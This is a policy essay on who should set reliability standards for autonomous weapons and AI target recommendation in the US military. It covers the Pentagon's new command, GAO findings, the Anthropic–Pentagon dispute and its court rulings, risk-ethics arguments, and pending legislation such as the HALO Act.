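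Nothing announced so far gives the Autonomous Warfare Command power to approve autonomous weapons. It may gain some control over testing. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal expected the command to overhaul how the Pentagon buys, tests and deploys drones. Pentagon officials were due to discuss the command's proposed authorities with Congress by the end of December. The planners noted that if Congress does not legislate, Defense Secretary Hegseth can delegate authorities he already has.

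Under the directive, the services design and test autonomous weapons, and combatant commanders use them as designed, tested and approved. The Special Operations Command already does both. The new command is also meant to have "service-like" powers, so one headquarters might write the drone's requirement, run its tests and operate it.

A team that builds, tests and flies the same drone should learn quickly from its mistakes, which is an advantage against an enemy who adapts. But one general would then be responsible for the schedule, the test results and success in battle, and each responsibility would be a reason to accept a high failure rate. The three officials' review would matter more, because they would be the first people outside the command who had to agree.

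### What ten projects can show

GAO asked ten Pentagon organisations about one AI project each, including projects for recognising targets and improving tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

- Six officials had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment.
- Four reported requirements that were not aligned with the six Responsible AI tenets, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring.
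- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after fielding.

The first result is the least worrying, because any tool that recommends targets carries risks in operation, and a team that has found some is probably better prepared than one that hasn't. The four officials whose offices had identified no risks may deserve more attention than the six whose offices had.

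The second result is more serious, because testers usually test what is in the requirements. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the four had no requirements that matched the tenets, which would be worse than a partial mismatch. But the tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction.

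The uncertainty about monitoring would matter a great deal for a learned system about to enter service. An autonomous weapon under senior review could not properly be fielded without a monitoring plan. But some of the ten projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably still be unsure about monitoring.

Ten projects cannot show how common these problems are. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and GAO cautioned that its findings do not represent them all. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The officials were also describing their own projects, which may have made their answers more favorable. They answered between June and August 2025, so their answers do not reflect any effects of the January 2026 strategy. The survey can still show that such gaps exist in the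 Pentagon's AI projects, including at the stage of writing requirements.

GAO's other findings do not depend on the sample. The division that promotes Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The council meant to resolve problems across the Pentagon did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, but it had done neither by 22 October.

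The division's parent office has also moved down the hierarchy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer used to report to the deputy defence secretary, but since August 2025 has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary also oversees early testing and is one of the three officials who decide whether development of an autonomous weapon may begin. Giving one official all these roles could make the rules more consistent, but it leaves fewer independent people to object.

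### The case for moving faster

The Pentagon argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. In a January speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". NSPM-11 criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and says that competitors meanwhile deployed autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight.

The US Government Accountability Office found in June 2025 that 79 major weapons programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years for the programmes it examined in 2019. An army that writes a drone's requirements in 2026 and receives it in 2038 will have tested it partly against tactics the enemy no longer uses. Test results for learned systems lose their value when tactics change, so speed and reliability can go together. A weapon that engineers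 update and retest every month may be safer than one that passed every test five years ago.

Some weapons also deserve faster approval than others. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Every month of delay leaves troops at bases under drone attack less protected, and the weapons' targets are machines. The weapons could still hit a friendly aircraft or a nearby town, but commanders can reduce both risks by choosing where to install them.

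The argument is much weaker as a reason to cut testing. GAO calls test and evaluation the "canary in the coal mine". Programmes often blame tests for delays when the tests have only exposed problems caused by unrealistic plans, and cutting the tests would not fix those problems. GAO recommends involving testers from the start of planning and testing early versions repeatedly, which could save time and find more faults. The Pentagon's policies for its largest programmes mostly did not require these practices.

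An army that adopts a new model within 30 days still has time to test the people who will use it. If it planted 50 errors among 5,000 recommendations, and reviewers spent five minutes on each recommendation, the test would take about 420 hours, or a week for ten reviewers.

Hegseth's comparison also treats very different uses of AI alike. "Imperfect alignment" wastes money when software misjudges how many spare tyres a base needs, but people die when it recommends striking the wrong building, and a faster process may repeat the error before anyone has investigated the first strike. The Pentagon has not published an estimate of how much of a typical delay comes from the senior review, or of how many lives an earlier start would save. It needs both figures to support its argument, particularly for weapons whose mistakes would harm civilians.

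GAO notes that the Pentagon originally promoted Responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, because troops are quicker to use tools they trust. Special operators in Somalia, for example, disconnected Maven, so they gained nothing at first from having it early.

### France and China

In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons, which the government had already rejected. These are weapons that could change their own rules of operation and act outside the limits a commander had set. The committee accepted partially autonomous weapons, which a commander may allow to identify and engage targets within limits of time and space. The Army's imaginary drone might therefore be acceptable in France, as long as it could not rewrite its own instructions. The state procurement agency, the DGA, both buys weapons and tests whether they meet their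 specifications, two jobs that the American system at least partly separates.

China has published a definition of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon but no procedure for approving weapons. In 2022 it told other governments at the UN talks that an unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon would apparently need all five features to qualify, so a drone that its operators could switch off would not count as unacceptable, even if it attacked the wrong vehicle half the time. China does not disclose which officials approve its weapons. The United States does, but neither it nor France publishes the failure rates its officials have accepted.

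## Who should set the standard

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in public about whether AI models such as Anthropic's Claude were reliable enough to fire weapons by themselves. The argument soon turned to who was entitled to decide.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military forbade two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and he later gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

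Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. Its chief executive wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He accepted that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable but that the Pentagon had not taken up the offer.

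The Pentagon's reply was mostly about authority. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold "any veto power" over the department. The government did not dispute this account, which came from an Anthropic executive, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the military, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. The department also said that it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions.

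On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk. That label bars a company from defence work, and the government normally reserves it for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

Neither side publicly gave a failure rate for Claude. Amodei's public statements included no test results and no threshold that Claude would have to meet, and Hegseth produced no test showing that Claude was good enough. Amodei told Michael in emails that the company's view came from Claude's training and testing and from knowing the models' "edge cases, and failure modes", but the court's summary of those emails quotes no figures. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the two sides disagreed about how often Claude would choose the wrong target or about what error rate would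 be acceptable.

They were also arguing about a use the Pentagon said it did not plan. On 28 February, the day after the deadline, the United States attacked Iran, with Claude running inside the software that generated and ranked targets. Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions covered this kind of decision aid, so nobody in the dispute was asking how reliable Claude had to be for this existing use.

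### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so two courts heard the case. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the first law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The judge also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

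On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

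When the judges heard arguments in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That unpredictability is a good reason not to let such a model fire a weapon, whichever company made it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to hear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in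 three major cases since 2018.

Neither court had to decide how reliable an autonomous weapon must be, and a rehearing won't decide it either. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can buy from another company. By late February, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to contracts that allowed use for all lawful purposes, according to Nolan.

### Reliable, and reliable enough

Calling a weapon "not reliable enough" combines two claims. The first is about how often it picks the wrong target, which testers can try to measure with trials. The second is that this is too often, which depends on whose lives count and for how much, and trials cannot settle that.

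Suppose an autonomous drone saves the life of one of its own side's soldiers in every 100 engagements, and kills three foreign civilians each time it attacks the wrong target. An official who counts all lives equally should accept the drone if it errs less than once in 300 engagements, because at that rate it saves three soldiers for every three civilians it kills. The limit changes with the official's values:

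| How the official counts a foreign civilian's life | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|
| Twice a soldier's, because soldiers accept danger | 1 in 600 engagements |
| The same as a soldier's | 1 in 300 |
| A tenth of a soldier's | 1 in 30 |

If tests show that the drone errs once in 200 engagements, only an official who gives very little weight to foreign lives should approve it. The three officials could accept the same test results and still disagree about approval because they weigh foreign lives differently.

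Neither Anthropic's engineers nor generals have special insight into how to weigh a soldier against a civilian. The engineers may know better than anyone how often Claude makes mistakes, and generals know far more than the engineers do about what the drone would achieve.

Assessing the evidence depends partly on value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist should be before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. To show that a weapon's failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 flawless trials for 95% confidence but 459 for 99%. A tester who picks 95% out of habit has decided, on behalf of the people the weapon might hit, that the extra certainty is not worth another 160 trials.

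### Imposing a risk on somebody else

*Acceptable Risk*, a 1981 book by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, argued that people accept options that carry risks, rather than risks in isolation, so the same risk can be acceptable in one choice and unacceptable in another. An official therefore can't judge whether an error rate of 1 in 300 is low enough without considering the alternatives. That rate might be tolerable if the alternative is shelling the town, but not if the alternative is circling for ten minutes to get a clearer picture.

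Fischhoff had also tested the common assumption that people accept whatever risks they currently live with. In a study published in 1978, he and his colleagues asked 76 Americans about 30 activities and technologies, and the participants generally thought the existing risks were too high. The human-baseline standard, which uses soldiers' current error rate as the limit for a machine, rests on the same assumption, even though civilians in a war zone live with that rate because they have no choice.

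In a 2003 paper, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Others may override this right only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person put at risk. Driving can meet this condition because drivers endanger one another and all get to use the roads.

It is much harder to meet for a shopkeeper in an enemy town, who bears some of the danger from the drone overhead while the army that launched it gets the benefits. A government could reply that the law of war is itself a fair system of risk-taking. It allows each side to put the other's civilians in some danger but forbids attacking them deliberately, which leaves civilians on both sides safer than if armies ignored the law. This reply is reasonable when two countries can attack each other's towns, but poor when one country flies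 drones over the other's cities and faces none over its own.

The government can use Fischhoff's point about options to make a better reply. If the army will attack the enemy vehicles in the town anyway, and the drone would hit fewer shops than the artillery, the shopkeeper should prefer the drone. But the shopkeeper should prefer a more reliable drone even more, so this reply does not justify skipping a safeguard that the army could easily have added. The reply also fails if the army would not have attacked without the drone.

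A ministry could check its own fairness by asking whether it would accept the same failure rate if the enemy used an identical drone to hunt for vehicles in the ministry's own towns. Officials who would accept 1 in 30 abroad but demand 1 in 600 at home value foreign civilians at a twentieth of their own. The check cannot restrain a government that is equally careless with its own people, but it would expose the most common kind of bias.

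### The developer

A developer has seen the training data, the internal tests and the failures that never reached a customer. Anthropic's warning is also more credible than most suppliers' claims, because the company was criticising its own product and risking a contract worth up to $200 million, though it may have gained some goodwill from other customers and its own staff. A supplier that tells the Pentagon its target recogniser is ready, by contrast, has a financial interest in saying so.

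The main objection is that nobody elected the developer. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that control of the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". There is also a practical worry that a commander could discover in the middle of a battle that the software won't help. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the administration, argues that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

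Anthropic's reply is fairly strong. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The limit on autonomous weapons was a contract term, and the California court found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and could not directly see how the military used Claude. A company that refuses to sell its product for one purpose sets a limit for that product, and the Pentagon can still set its own limit and buy elsewhere.

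Blanche's objection would be stronger if every leading developer refused, because a few executives could then keep the best models out of autonomous weapons without a vote. According to Nolan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in February that the company would push for the same limits as Anthropic. But competition is more likely to lower the standard. If one supplier insists on a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and another will sell at 1 in 100, the less careful supplier gets the contract. Developers should be free to refuse, and they should have to hand over their test results and known failures when they sell, but they are badly placed to set the standard for everyone.

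### The military

The armed forces know what a weapon is for, what the enemy is doing and what will happen if the weapon arrives late. Their own troops can die when it misses a real target. They are also accountable, since officers can face courts martial and an elected president commands them.

Under the Pentagon's formula of "any lawful use", in practice the Pentagon, rather than the law, decides how reliable AI must be. The law of war sets no general failure rate, and the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons leaves the acceptable level to officials.

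The Pentagon would have a conflict of interest in setting the standard, because it gets most of the benefit from a weapon while foreign civilians bear much of the risk. Its incentives should make it fairly strict about friendly fire, because American families will ask what happened. It has less incentive to be strict about civilian deaths in an enemy town, because the victims' families have far less influence over who gets promoted.

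Defenders can point out that armed forces sometimes bind themselves more tightly than the law does. The Obama administration, for example, required "near certainty" that a strike would not kill civilians. But such restraint is fragile, and the next administration loosened the rule for Somalia. Accountability also requires outsiders to know what error rate officials accepted. If an official approves a drone that errs once in 200 engagements and never records the figure, voters cannot object to it.

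### Independent testers

Testers who neither build a weapon nor want to acquire it are the best people to judge how reliable it is. Their promotions don't depend on the weapon arriving on time, and they can compare competing products in the same trials.

Testers can still influence how reliable the AI must be, often without noticing. A test with two civilian vehicles on the range will produce fewer wrong engagements than one with 200, so this seemingly technical choice partly determines how much protection civilians get. Testers also need secret information about enemy tactics, which usually means working inside the government and depending on it for money. The Pentagon's operational test office lost about half its staff in 2025, and the administration's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous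 Weapons Rules* (2026).

The answer to both problems is to take some choices away from the testers and protect them when they make the rest. Somebody with political authority should set the limit, the confidence level and the number of civilians in the test before the trials begin. The testers should run the trials and send the results directly to people who can act on them, without asking the customer's permission. This would also make it harder to quietly punish the testers by cutting their budget, because the recipients would notice if the results stopped arriving.

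### Congress and the HALO Act

A legislature is the obvious body to decide how much protection strangers should get, because it makes similar choices about pollution, medicines and roads. Its members argue in public, and voters can remove them. It also controls the military's budget.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026, would write much of the Pentagon's existing directive into law, so that a future defence secretary could not simply rewrite it. The senior officials who review weapons under the directive would still do so before development and again before fielding. They would have to verify, among other things, that a weapon's outcomes are "sufficiently accurate" and that testers have assessed its reliability and "risk margins" in realistic conditions. The testing section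 requires weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", but neither it nor the review section specifies a failure rate, a confidence level or a minimum number of trials.

The bill would still change a good deal:

- **Defensive weapons near civilians.** The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships from senior review. The bill would remove this exemption if the weapon's engagement zone includes a densely populated area. A Patriot battery beside a city would then need a review of whether it can tell military targets from civilian ones.
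- **Cheap weapons.** Every weapon the bill covers would need realistic testing, whatever route the Pentagon used to buy it. The tests would have to include "realistic civilian presence", and the operational test office would have to approve the plans.
- **Lost communications.** An uncrewed weapon that lost contact with its operators could not go on to choose new targets by itself.
- **Failures in service.** The test office would keep a central record of incidents and unintended behaviour, which could eventually supply the failure rates that nobody publishes now.

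Decision aids would get less attention. The testing rules cover weapons that use AI to recommend or rank targets, but such weapons would remain exempt from senior review if they could not also fire by themselves. Under the bill, testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject the machine's suggestions. The bill should require this test, because it is the most important one for a tool like Maven.

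One bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI in any way that "poses an unacceptable level of risk to the safety of an individual", but the prohibition itself does not define "unacceptable". Every weapon endangers somebody, so the bill would leave officials to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Members of Congress may have good reasons to leave out a number. They can't know what a ship's gun or a city drone will be able to achieve in 2035, and a single limit would be too strict for one and too lax for the other. But a law could require the three officials to write down, for each weapon, the highest failure rate they will accept in each setting, the confidence level, and how they weighed civilians against troops. The officials would send this to the defence committees before fielding the weapon, so legislators could reject a figure without having to come up with one themselves.

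Schiff's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill two days later. The committee mostly followed a rival bill from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and added large parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Its draft would put the Pentagon's review process into law, require records of how a weapon selected its targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. In the draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House's draft included no comparable rules to strengthen human control, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

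Other members proposed prohibitions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, argues that some decisions, beginning with the launch of nuclear weapons, must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". Under that rule, no failure rate would be low enough to let AI make those decisions. In July Representatives Beyer and Barrett, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill to put human oversight into law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

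The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was close to its final form in the text dated 8 December. Its procurement and research titles include sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and an alternative route for testing weapons. No section heading in those two titles mentions human judgement or the review of autonomous weapons, but the bill has nine divisions, and such rules could appear elsewhere in it.

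Critics of letting Congress set the standard can also cite its record. *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, from the Stimson Center, reports that the previous year's defence bill would have rolled back testing requirements, with wide support from the defence industry. Laws also tend to include waivers. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict argues in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* that when AI could kill civilians with little human involvement, Congress should have to vote for a system before the military uses it, and should not let the president waive the rules freely. A vote on every drone would probably be unworkable, but Congress might be able to vote on each new class of weapon that attacks people or operates in cities.

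A more basic objection is that Congress represents Americans, not the foreigners these weapons may kill. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75% of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. This is useful support for a law, but none of the people polled lived where the drones are used. The best reply is that Congress at least has to debate openly, so journalists, allies and aid organisations can speak for foreigners, which they cannot do in a closed Pentagon review.

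### Agreement between states

Unlike a national law, an international standard could give the shopkeeper's own government a part in writing it, and the same rule would protect the towns of every state that signed. This comes closest to the fair system of risk-taking that Hansson describes.

Agreement is difficult because the states that expect to lead in autonomous weapons have the least reason to accept limits, and any one of them can block a text at the UN talks. A government could also sign a numerical limit on error rates and then misreport its test results, since foreign inspectors cannot measure a target recogniser's error rate by looking at the drone.

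Willing states could agree on a treaty without the rest, as they did with cluster munitions. It could include measures that are easier to check than a failure rate, such as a timer that ends each search, a ban on attacking people, or a log that investigators can read afterwards. It would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, but it would give their allies a reason to ask difficult questions before operating alongside them or buying their weapons.

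### The people at risk

Nobody has asked the shopkeeper what the standard should be. The shopkeeper has the strongest moral claim to be asked, because they may lose the most from a mistake and have the least say in preventing it.

An enemy's civilians cannot hold a veto. Many would refuse any weapon at any failure rate, as most people would if it were used on their own street. Their government could also pressure them to refuse. If an army needed their consent, it could not fight even a purely defensive war.

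Armies could do much more to consult the people at risk from autonomous weapons without giving them a veto. Some of these people are easy to consult. An American ally that hosts US forces can demand the test results before the weapons operate near its towns. A government trying to retake its own occupied territory represents the civilians there, at least in part, since they could be harmed by the weapon's errors and may also gain from its success.

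Somebody would have to represent civilians in an enemy state. American safety rules already require a representative of a weapon's users to agree in writing before an official accepts a serious risk. The Pentagon could appoint a second representative for civilians, perhaps from its specialists in preventing civilian harm. This person would have the right to see the test data and to record a dissent that goes to Congress. An employee of the attacking army is a weak substitute for the civilians themselves, but could at least ask how the drone performs in a market street, and the official would have to answer before signing.

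Survivors of earlier strikes could also give evidence. Barakat, who lost an arm in the 2019 raid in Syria, could tell a review panel what a car full of olive workers looks like on an ordinary evening, and testers could then add that scenario to their trials.
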